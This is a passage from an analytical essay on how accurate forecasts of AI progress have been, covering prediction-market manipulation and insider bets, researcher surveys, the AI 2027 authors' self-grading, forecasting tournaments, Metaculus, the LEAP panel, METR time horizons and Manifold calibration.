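Play money should avoid this problem, but Rosenbloom and Notz suggested that it can let unsuccessful traders stay in the market. With real money, they run out and leave, but some play-money sites keep them trading. NewsFutures, for example, topped up players whose balance fell too low. If play money gradually moves to the best forecasters, accuracy should improve over time. Gruca and colleagues tested this on the Hollywood Stock Exchange's forecasts for 568 films released from 1999 to 2002 and found no significant gain. They suspect that the arrival of inexperienced players cancelled out the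 improvement, since the number of registered traders grew from 350,000 in 1999 to more than a million by May 2003.

The Iowa market limits each account to $500, partly to stop rich traders from dominating. Kalshi's licence lets it operate without stake limits. The median Kalshi trade is $35 in the data that Bürgi and colleagues collected, but Le found that the 0.15% of Kalshi trades above 10,000 contracts account for about 15% of all contracts traded.

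In Kalshi's political markets, Le found that large trades took place at less accurate prices than small ones, the opposite of what we would expect if people bet more when they know more. His estimates imply that an event priced at 70 cents happened about 73% of the time when someone bought a single contract, and about 81% of the time in trades of more than 100 contracts. A longer wait does not explain the gap, because the large trades tended to take place closer to the time the outcome was known. Trade size made almost no difference in sports, and on Polymarket the political gap was smaller and could be chance. Le does not claim that large trades cause the error.

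### Manipulators and insiders

Some people bet to change the price rather than to profit from it. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, note that politicians have often bet on themselves to make themselves look more likely to win. They tested how well such bets work on 817 Manifold markets, randomly choosing whether to bet the price up by five percentage points, bet it down by five, or do nothing. Other traders reversed part of the change, mostly in the first week, but the effect was still visible after 60 days. Traders may have taken the new price as a sign that someone had information they lacked.

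Markets were harder to move if they had more traders or a copy on another platform. Manifold's AGI market has a counterpart on another platform, since it copies a Metaculus question. The researchers repeated the experiment on Manifold markets whose currency traders could exchange for dollars, and the results were broadly similar, with other traders still not fully correcting the price. However, five points is a small change, and traders might not believe a much larger one.

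Real money also attracts people who already know the answer, and their bets can make a price more accurate. *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett and O'Hara, 2026) describes how members of a Miami fraternity learned from Jeff Bezos's stepson about the family's plans for the 2026 Super Bowl. They correctly bet on Kalshi that Bezos would not attend, and the price of "yes" fell from about 70 cents to 30.

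Bartlett and O'Hara studied 41.6 million Kalshi trades and found that trades had a larger lasting effect on prices in markets about one person or company than in markets about the wider economy or financial markets. But "yes" contracts on single people and companies were overpriced at every price level, so informed traders had not corrected the general optimism. This group includes contracts on whether an AI company will release a model by a certain date.

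Insiders may also bet too late to make the price useful as a forecast. Six new Polymarket accounts made about $1.2 million on the US-Israeli strike on Iran of 28 February 2026 (Mitts and Ofir, 2026, *From Iran to Taylor Swift*). One placed its first bet 71 minutes before the news broke, when the market still put the chance of a strike at 17%. In January, a week-old account had become the largest holder of "yes" contracts on the fall of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, before the public learned of the American raid (Fortune, 2026). Prosecutors have since charged a soldier with turning $33,000 into more than $400,000 on Maduro's capture (Tupikova, 2026, *Polymarket Referred Dozens of Its Own Traders to the Justice Department*).

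Mitts and Ofir searched two years of Polymarket data for similar bets, looking for unusual size, timing and profit. They flagged 210,718 combinations of an account and a market, in which the traders won 69.9% of the time and made about $143 million in unusual profits. Part of that win rate is due to selecting bets for profit, and they acknowledge that some of the pattern may be coincidence. Informed bets can also be small. In October 2026, Kalshi was examining a few small bets that had correctly named the next White House press secretary, according to Scripps News' *Kalshi scrutinizing long-shot bets that correctly predicted Trump’s next press secretary* (2026).

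One of the suspicious traders in Mitts and Ofir's study appeared to know in advance about the launch of OpenAI's browser. Such cases make it harder to judge bettors by their record on AI. Someone who works at an AI company can win many bets on launch dates without being any better than an outsider at forecasting what AI will be able to do in ten years.

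## How accurate have AI researchers' survey answers and public predictions been?

Most published dates for advanced AI come from people who won't lose money or be scored if they are wrong. Enough of their predictions can now be checked to show how accurate such forecasts are.

The older record is poor. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala compared 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. The experts disagreed widely, and their predictions resembled those of non-experts and those that had already failed. Both experts and non-experts most often predicted that AI was 15 to 25 years away. Many of the dates were still in the future, so Armstrong and Sotala could show that experts had no visible advantage, but not how accurate they would be. In its report on the 2023 survey, Breezy Scroll cited 2012 research with similar findings and quoted Émile Torres of Case Western Reserve University,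 who said such polls "don't have a good track record".

### The 2016 survey, seven years later

The researchers in the 2016 survey also gave dates for narrower milestones, such as AI beating the best players of the video game StarCraft II or writing a high-school essay that would earn high marks. Many of these dates have passed, so these answers are easier to grade than their answers about HLMI.

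In early 2023 a reviewer compared the median answers with what AI systems could do by then. The researchers had predicted that about nine milestones would be reached by that point, and ten had been. Their Brier score, on a scale from 0 (best) to 1, was 0.21, a little better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. The reviewer then lengthened and shortened every forecast wait by a factor of 1.5, so that six years became nine or four. Both changes worsened the score, to 0.26 for the later dates and 0.29 for the earlier ones, so the researchers' dates were not clearly too early or too late.

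That result depends on a few close judgments. DeepMind's AlphaStar had outperformed 99.8% of human StarCraft II players but not the very best, and the reviewer first counted the milestone as met, then changed his mind. He also counted as met a milestone for writing a sorting program given only a description of a sorted list and some examples. A researcher at AI Impacts, the project that runs the surveys, objected that language models had already seen such programs in their training data.

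He did not count the essay milestone, because he could find no essay written entirely by ChatGPT that had earned high marks, and one teacher had given its history essays 9 out of 20 or less. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* put that milestone at 2026, so if he had counted it, it would have come about three years earlier than forecast. Microsoft's Bing chatbot came out just too late for the review. Including it would have raised the count to eleven and worsened the score to 0.24, almost the same score as answering 50% every time would get.

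The review was also stricter than the survey. The researchers had forecast when a milestone would be feasible, whether or not anyone attempted it, while the reviewer looked for a public demonstration. The researchers had given a 90% chance that AI would beat humans at Angry Birds by then, but nobody had demonstrated it, probably because no leading laboratory had tried. The reviewer estimated a 40% to 50% chance that the laboratories could have reached two of four such neglected milestones if they had started a year earlier.

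The 2022 survey cast more doubt on the 2016 survey's good result. One critic noted that researchers still put several milestones about five years away, including some that ChatGPT reached a few months later and at least one that AI had already reached. He suspected that the 2016 group had been lucky. The forecasts had at least moved in the right direction, with the median predicted wait for AI to answer open-ended questions falling from ten years in 2016 to about three in 2022.

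### Two wordings, 69 years apart

The year by which surveyed researchers gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving barely changed between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then moved 13 years earlier in the 2023 survey. The 2016 answers implied 2061, and AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) gave 2059, which a later analysis changed to 2060. The 2023 survey, taken eleven months after ChatGPT's launch, gave 2047. It also drew on researchers from six publication venues rather than two, so the samples differ.

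The researchers also forecast "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Grace and her co-authors calculated both forecasts from the 2023 answers.

| Event | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI (every task) | 2027 | 2047 |
| Full automation of labor (every occupation) | 2037 | 2116 |

An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every occupation. Full automation should therefore come no later than HLMI, but the researchers put it 69 years later. The gap was even larger in the 2022 survey, where the date for full automation was 2164.

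Sarma and colleagues write that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability, which would explain a delay. But AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) asked respondents to consider whether full automation was feasible, not whether it would be adopted. The order of the questions may matter more. Before the question on full automation, respondents gave dates for individual jobs such as truck driver and surgeon, and named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated, which may have brought the hardest cases to mind.

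Smaller changes in wording also change the answers, by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same, according to Sarma and colleagues. The 2016 survey asked some researchers when a milestone would have a 50% chance of having arrived, and others how likely it was to arrive within a set number of years. For a song good enough for the US top forty, the first group's median answer was ten years, but the second group gave only a 27.5% chance within ten years, when a consistent answer would have been 50%.

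The researchers' answers can't be calibrated on both questions. If machines can do every task by 2050, the HLMI forecast will look good and the full-automation forecast will look decades too late, even though both came from the same survey. Adamczewski recommends combining the answers to the two questions and showing how widely people disagree, not just the average. That gives a fairer picture of what researchers think, but it doesn't show which wording led to better forecasts. The two forecasts are much closer in the near term, with only ten years between the dates by which researchers gave a 10% chance.

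A market would give traders a reason to correct such a contradiction. Suppose it sold a contract on each event that pays $1 if the event happens by 2047, at 50 cents for HLMI and 20 cents for full automation. A trader could buy full automation for 20 cents and bet against HLMI for 50. If machines reach HLMI by 2047, the full automation contract pays her $1, and if they don't, her bet against HLMI does. She pays 70 cents for at least $1, and trades like hers would push the prices towards each other. However, she would have to wait until 2047 for some of the money, and the prices could be consistent and still wrong.

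*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought* reports a newer survey in the series, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024. According to Todd, the median researcher expected AI to solve an open mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. Todd says AI seems to have solved one of those problems in September 2026, about 28 years earlier. If the chance is the same every year, a 50% chance by 2054 means about a 2% chance in the first year and 5% within two. One such event doesn't prove that the researchers were badly calibrated, but if they were well calibrated, they were very unlucky.

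### How the authors of AI 2027 graded themselves

Some people later grade the predictions they publish. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) describes month by month how AI might take over AI research during 2027. It includes many numbers so that others can check its predictions.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, gave each numerical prediction a pace, where 1 means that progress matched the scenario and 0.5 means that it was half as fast. For example, the scenario had the most valuable AI companies worth $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI was worth $300 billion at publication and took about six months, until October, to reach $500 billion, a pace of roughly a third.

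Lifland and Kokotajlo found that, averaged over categories of prediction, progress ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Averaging over individual predictions gives 75%, and taking their median gives 84%, but Lifland and Kokotajlo consider these two figures less informative.

The individual results were also mixed. In the scenario, AI would score 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. The length of coding task that AI can complete grew at 1.04 times the pace of the forecasting model's central path, but 0.66 times the pace of the published curve, which contained an error.

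With more data in July 2026, they raised the overall figure to about 75%. They considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, but their median dates were later, because AGI could arrive decades after 2027 but only a year or two before it. They should therefore have expected events to fall behind the scenario more often than not, so the lag does not by itself mean that they were too optimistic. Since a scenario describes one path and gives no probabilities, comparing events with its pace can't show whether they were well calibrated.

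Their later forecasts did include probabilities, and one of these soon proved badly wrong. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had barely changed and that they felt somewhat more confident. Less than three months later METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that AI itself had caused perhaps 80% of the increase.

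Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI had multiplied the pace of progress by about 1.7, five months ahead of the scenario. Even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of this below 4%. All of them now expect that, unless developers deliberately slow down, a company in 2027 will probably be better off with only AI researchers than with the best human researchers and no AI. METR's figure is uncertain, since METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate.

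### Todd's comparison of several groups

Todd compared several groups' forecasts with about 18 months of AI progress up to October 2026. He concluded that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that something company leaders expect in six months tends to happen in six to 18 months.

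His comparison mostly sets a group's central forecast beside the result. The table shows some of the forecasts he used.

| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks that people do with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
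| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company | *AI 2027*: $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |

In every row the outcome came sooner or was larger than forecast. Todd thinks his own forecasts were too slow partly because he misread exponential growth. On an exponential trend, a rise in a benchmark score from 2% to 4% is as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, but he had treated it more like a rise from 10% to 12%.

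The comparison measures whether forecasts were too slow or too fast, which is only part of calibration. A forecaster whose median is too low can still be well calibrated if results fall outside her stated ranges about as often as she expects. The ranking also changes with the question. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked in spring 2026 when AI would have an 80% success rate on software tasks that take an expert eight hours, the median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037.

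A forecast's apparent accuracy also depends on which quantities a reviewer checks. *AI 2027* was far too low on revenue and too high on SWE-bench Verified, so it would seem too cautious to a reviewer who checked only revenue and too bold to one who checked only the benchmark.

### Other reviews reach the opposite verdict

Jessica Taylor's yearly review, *2025 in AI predictions*, covers 12 public predictions about 2025, made between 2023 and 2025. One was right, one was partly right and ten were wrong. Nine of those ten overestimated AI. Elon Musk, for instance, said in 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by 2025. Taylor marked this "mostly false", since AI is much better at some things than others, which makes the claim hard to judge.

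AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) reports similar results. By September 2026, five of the 11 predictions it tracks had been settled, and only one was right. The correct prediction was that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it came from one side of a bet. The four wrong ones include Musk's, a prediction by OpenAI's Sam Altman that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and one by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that AI would soon write 90% of code.

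Taylor warns that people who make striking predictions about the near future tend to be those who expect the most from AI. The Ledger deliberately collects the "loudest" predictions, so it has the same bias. Todd's forecasts came largely from surveys and panels, where people answer whether or not they have something striking to say. Both kinds of review can therefore be right. Most people underestimated AI over these 18 months, while the public predictions that drew the most attention overestimated it.

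The reviewers' methods also affected the results. In March 2025, Amodei said his prediction would come true within three to six months. Taylor judged it false in September 2025 and said the number of lines of code was not a relevant measure. Under Todd's rule of thumb, the prediction would have had until September 2026.

The fourth miss in the Ledger is the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 claim that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, so hospitals should stop training them. The Ledger reports that the number of US radiologists grew by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. That counts against his advice about training, but headcounts don't measure whether AI reads scans better than radiologists do. Graders can also be too generous to predictions with several parts. Lee reports that Nathan Benaich requires every condition of a prediction to hold, not just the easiest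 one.

Sceptics have misjudged AI as well. The psychologist Gary Marcus correctly predicted that by the end of 2025 no single AI system would solve more than four of a set of tasks he had agreed with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. But when Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted AI's progress in mathematics in July 2025, Marcus called it "pure fantasy". Todd counts Schmidt among the few who predicted that progress. Taylor marked one of her own predictions wrong because she had expected language models to still fail some simple word puzzles in 2025.

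Changing a question's deadline can reverse the ranking of two forecasters. In 2024 Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. None did, so his Brier score was 0.36, worse than the 0.0004 of a researcher who relied on the 2024 survey and gave about 2%. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. If the question had been whether AI would do so by the end of 2026, and the judge accepted that solution, McLau's 60% would have scored 0.16. The researcher, who would have given 5% for the longer period, would have scored about 0.90.

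The deadlines for some of the company leaders' boldest predictions are close. In 2025 Musk said that an AI smarter than any human at anything might arrive that year and, if not, would arrive in 2026 "for sure". Anthropic expected AI to match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by early 2027.

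## How accurate have forecasters been who are scored but do not bet?

Forecasters in tournaments and on platforms can lose reputation or a prize if they score badly, but not their own money. On AI questions, most of them have underestimated progress, although one group's forecasts were close on several benchmarks in 2025.

### The 2022 persuasion tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on dangers such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They worked through four stages, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Participants made their last changes on 31 October 2022,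 a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion, neither the experts nor the superforecasters had moved the other side's views by much. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. Karger and his co-authors suspect that people look for evidence that confirms their views when embarrassing feedback is far off. If so, the prospect of a score makes people much more careful when forecasting next year than when forecasting 2050.

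By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Four of them were about AI scores on three benchmarks and an AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, superforecasters had given the outcomes that occurred on these four questions a 9.7% probability, and experts in the field had given them 24.6%.

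A forecast that gives the actual outcome a low probability can be reasonable, because a benchmark score can take many values. Someone who spreads her probability evenly over ten ranges gives only 10% to the correct one. But AI did better than forecast on all four questions. Rapid improvement in language models contributed to all four misses, so they are closer to one large miss than to four separate ones.

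Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Experts were more accurate on AI but not overall, partly because forecasts underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in green technology. Experts overestimated green technology more than superforecasters did. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

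Superforecasters expected less change than experts in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts worse on AI and better on climate technology. The experts might have ranked first if the tournament had included more AI questions, or last if it had included more climate questions.

The Forecasting Research Institute found that the median of all participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. This gap was much larger than the one between superforecasters and experts. The median may also have been more accurate than assuming no change, while individuals were not. Neither was more accurate than extending the current trend.

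Tournament participants did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose average score would have been at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. Participants' short-run accuracy was almost unrelated to their views on long-run risk. When the next set of questions settles in 2030, it will be possible to check whether accuracy over five to eight years is related to those views.

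### The AI Digest survey

At the end of 2024 the website AI Digest invited people to forecast AI progress in 2025, and 421 took part. Most were early in their careers, and half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. AI Digest ranked them on a public leaderboard. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, later published an analysis of the results.

Participants could also give an 80% range, one they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. The last column of the table shows how many of these ranges contained it. Over many questions, about 80% of a well-calibrated group's ranges should contain the answer.

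| Quantity at the end of 2025 | Starting value in the survey | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% ranges containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
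| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

On the five benchmarks, the ranges contained the answer about 81% of the time on average. This is limited evidence of excellent calibration, because only 111 to 149 people gave a usable range on each question and a single outcome decided whether each range was right. The table therefore reflects only seven events. Epoch AI raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its analysis, so the 85.8% figure may refer to the old result.

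The near-perfect median for FrontierMath is partly luck, because the errors of early and late respondents cancelled out. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, and the best reported score jumped from 2% to about 25%. The median was about 30% too low among people who answered before the announcement and about 10% too high among those who answered after it. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, 138 of the ranked participants answered before o3 and 275 after it. The later group may have started from too high a number, since OpenAI ran the test itself and Epoch AI's own runs gave o3 no more than 18.7%.

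Forecasts were furthest off on revenue. The survey's starting figure for OpenAI was several months old, and Epoch AI puts the three companies' true total at the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. Revenue then grew almost fivefold in a year, while many participants expected it to double or triple. Even tripling the correct starting figure would have given a forecast of $19.2 billion, well below the outcome.

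Some participants forecasting Cybench scores had reasoned that AI companies would avoid publishing high scores, because strong hacking ability would bring more scrutiny. Forecasting the best published score therefore also means forecasting what companies choose to test and report.

AI Digest also asked for the probability that OpenAI would raise its official risk rating for its models in several areas. The median participant gave 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting on their own, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose, so the median forecasts have a Brier score of about 0.26, roughly what someone would get by answering 50% each time. Three questions are too few to judge calibration, but the participants did forecast benchmark scores better than some of the consequences.

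Participants who expected HLMI by 2030 forecast the benchmarks about as well as those who expected it later. The later group's average score was slightly higher, but the difference could easily be chance (p = .39). People who expected HLMI earlier tended to forecast higher benchmark scores, so the results could have favoured one side. Epoch AI points out that two people can expect the same benchmark scores and still disagree by decades about HLMI. For example, one of them may doubt that the benchmarks measure what most jobs require.

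The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, notes that the group was about right on benchmarks and that the group's median date for HLMI was 2030. It says this would "naively" put the world roughly on track for HLMI in 2030. Participants with later dates scored similarly, which weakens that inference because the same evidence would support their dates just as well.

Several of the project's staff did well. Jonas Vollmer came 10th of 413, Thomas Larsen 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo 41st. They beat most participants on Cybench and on public concern about AI. But Vollmer's worst forecast was on SWE-bench Verified, and Larsen's and Kokotajlo's were on RE-Bench, because they expected faster progress than occurred. Their colleague Eli Lifland settled the questions and chose the scoring method, so he stayed anonymous on the public ranking.

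AI Digest and the AI Futures Project ran the survey again for 2026 and closed it on 25 January. It covers benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up work, but nobody can grade the forecasts until the year ends.

### Metaculus on AI questions

Metaculus has graded far more AI questions than either of those projects. In 2023 it analysed all 152 of its settled AI questions in response to a critic who called its performance "near chance". On the 64 yes-or-no questions, the crowd's forecast had a Brier score of 0.207, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50%. The critic's figure of 0.237 came from a smaller set of questions.

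The score also depends on how predictable the questions were. Metaculus simulated a perfectly calibrated crowd on these 64 questions, and it scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. The record is therefore consistent with perfect calibration, but 64 questions are too few to confirm it.

Metaculus also publishes a forecast that gives more weight to people with good records and extremizes the result. On yes-or-no questions, it scored 0.182, better than the plain crowd forecast's 0.207. On the 88 questions that asked for a number or a date, it did slightly worse, at 0.103 compared with 0.096. Metaculus in effect scores these questions by averaging the Brier scores for every possible threshold, such as "above 50%" and "above 60%". The crowd had been overconfident on the numerical questions it got most wrong, and extremizing made that worse. Extremizing helps only when the crowd is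 too cautious, which was not always the case on AI questions.

In 2019, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned a forecasting tournament on AI progress, for which Metaculus offered prize money. The questions had time horizons from six months to more than six years, and 69 of the 111 had clear answers by June 2023. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) scored the forecasts that stood when each question closed.

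Across all the questions, he found no bias towards fast or slow progress, because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. Forecasters underestimated scores on AI benchmarks, and they overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of papers published in several branches of AI research. They also slightly overestimated economic measures such as the share prices of technology companies, though that could be chance.

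Prieto doubts that all of these quantities measure AI progress. The list of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers mostly contains machines that run scientific simulations, and the number of papers in a six-month period depends on when conference deadlines fall. The benchmark results are therefore more relevant, and the forecasters expected slower progress on them than occurred. Most of the questions also resolved before or soon after ChatGPT came out.

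The forecasters were not very accurate on AI questions. Prieto used a logarithmic score, where higher is better and spreading probability evenly over the possible answers earns zero. The forecasts averaged 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on Metaculus, and about 70% scored above zero. Prieto suggests that the AI questions may have been harder, or that forecasters may have put less effort into them. Scores were low despite the prizes, but we can't tell whether the prizes helped because there was no group without them for comparison.

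Forecasts that were too optimistic tended to be very wrong. The true value was more likely to fall below the forecast's 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th. If the forecasts were well calibrated, it would fall between the 10th and the 50th four times as often as below the 10th.

Prieto found no sign that forecasts were less accurate on questions that took about two years to settle than on those that settled within a year. That is encouraging for near-term forecasts, but it can't be extended to forecasts of events decades away.

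According to Sarma and colleagues, the Metaculus crowd was among the best-calibrated forecasters in another contest, in which the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt tracked predictions of AI benchmarks from 2021 to 2023.

No one seems to have published a similar analysis of Metaculus's AI questions since 2023. Metaculus's recent contests compare people with AI forecasting systems and don't measure how well anyone forecasts AI. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be chance. The gap was about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

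### LEAP and the length of tasks AI can do

The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel is the best current source of scored forecasts on AI. *Introducing LEAP* describes it as a three-year project that follows the same groups of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Panellists regularly answer new questions, so their near-term forecasts can be checked against results within months.

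In spring 2026 the institute asked them about METR's "time horizon", which measures the difficulty of the software tasks that AI can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and records how long they take. It then has each AI model attempt the same tasks several times, and fits a curve that gives the model's chance of success for each task length. The 80% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 80%.

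A model with an 80% time horizon of three hours should therefore succeed about four times out of five on tasks that take a human expert three hours. The model usually finishes much faster. The measure covers self-contained programming, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks whose results a computer can check, so it doesn't show that the model could do three hours of ordinary office work.

When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model. The Forecasting Research Institute noted that this was already within the range of the median forecasts with more than seven months of the year left.

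The median panellist forecast a time horizon of 3.4 hours by the end of December, in effect a return to an earlier, slower trend. To reach that figure, the time horizon had to double about every seven months, which is close to the average rate from 2019 to 2025, but progress had recently been faster. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) gives a doubling time of four months for METR's earlier chart, and at that rate the time horizon would have reached about 6.4 hours.

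Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the 2025 AI Digest survey, made a similar choice. In January 2026, she forecast that the 50% time horizon, the task length at which AI succeeds half the time, would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with a 20th to 80th percentile range of 15 to 40 hours. The longest time horizon when she made the forecast was about five hours. The long-run trend pointed to a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, but she set her median higher because progress might have sped up.

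Seven weeks later, METR estimated a new model's time horizon at about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) concluded that her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative. The estimate had not passed her median forecast, and METR's margin of error ran from about 5 to 66 hours, but AI had made in weeks much of the progress she had expected to take a year.

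Evidence since May points to a figure even further above the panel's medians. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results. On 20 November METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with much longer tasks. Newsroom America reports that capabilities on some tasks are still improving exponentially. The year-end figure will therefore almost certainly exceed all three LEAP medians, unless the new tasks lower METR's estimates for existing models.

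The time horizon figures are uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated them to allow for doubt about how long the tasks take people. A consistent error in those times could make every time horizon up to 2.3 times too long or too short, so the May result could be anywhere from about 1.3 to 7 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The same error would also affect the starting value of 1.5 hours, so it would not explain why the panel expected such slow growth.

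METR's update also included tasks that require judgement, and AI did worse on those. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These weaknesses matter for the panel's AGI dates because LEAP's demanding definition covers nearly all non-physical professional work, not just tasks with checkable results.

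Assuming that AGI arrives before 2100, the median superforecaster expects it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050. These dates also depend on opinion, because the question asks when most of the panel will agree that AGI exists, so a panellist who expects her colleagues to be slow to accept it should give a later date than when she thinks AGI will arrive. Half of the AI Digest participants expected HLMI by 2030, earlier than either median, even though HLMI also covers physical work.

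The panel has raised its estimates of AI's impact. In the summer of 2025 and again in the spring of 2026, the institute asked how large that impact will be by 2040, on a ten-point scale that the forecaster Nate Silver devised. Level 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity, and level 9 is comparable to agriculture. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. A well-calibrated forecaster can't predict which way her next revision will go, so if the panel keeps raising its estimates, its earlier ones were probably too low.

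## How accurate have people been who bet on AI progress?

The record consists of thousands of settled markets on AI news, most of them using play money, and a few public wagers between individuals. On Manifold, prices on AI questions have been about as accurate as prices on other subjects, good near a market's close and weak at its start. Only two of the personal wagers described below have ended, and the people who bet against fast progress lost both.

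### Play-money markets

Manifold has the largest number of settled questions on AI. *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?*, an analysis on the rationality and AI forum LessWrong, uses the price of each yes-or-no market three days after it opened, halfway through its life, and three days before it settled. It groups the markets by the tags users gave them, so one market can count under several topics.

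The analysis compares the prices with a rule that gives every market in a topic the same probability, the share that ended in "yes". For the 4,215 markets tagged "AI", that share was 31.8%, so the rule's Brier score is 0.318 × 0.682 = 0.217. The reported results imply that prices scored about 0.181 three days after opening, 0.149 at the halfway point and 0.079 three days before the end. The table gives the prices' percentage improvement on this rule, where 0% means no improvement and 100% means perfect forecasts.

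| Manifold tag | Markets | Ended in "yes" | Three days after opening | Halfway | Three days before the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 4,215 | 31.8% | 16.5% | 31.2% | 63.7% |
| Technical AI timelines | 962 | 36.8% | 15.6% | 29.5% | 63.1% |
| OpenAI | 1,314 | 33.6% | 23.0% | 40.2% | 68.3% |
| Large language models | 316 | 33.5% | 11.3% | 32.3% | 66.7% |
| AI safety | 464 | 24.4% | 10.9% | 27.5% | 65.6% |
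| Competition mathematics | 359 | 44.0% | 8.9% | 18.5% | 41.2% |
| US politics (for comparison) | 6,146 | 35.6% | 25.3% | 38.2% | 67.1% |

AI ranked 42nd and technical AI timelines 47th in early accuracy among the 100 largest topics, so traders were about average at forecasting AI. They did better on news about OpenAI than on AI in general. Competition mathematics, where AI has advanced faster than many forecasters expected, was one of the hardest topics, but that tag includes questions about human contestants as well as AI.

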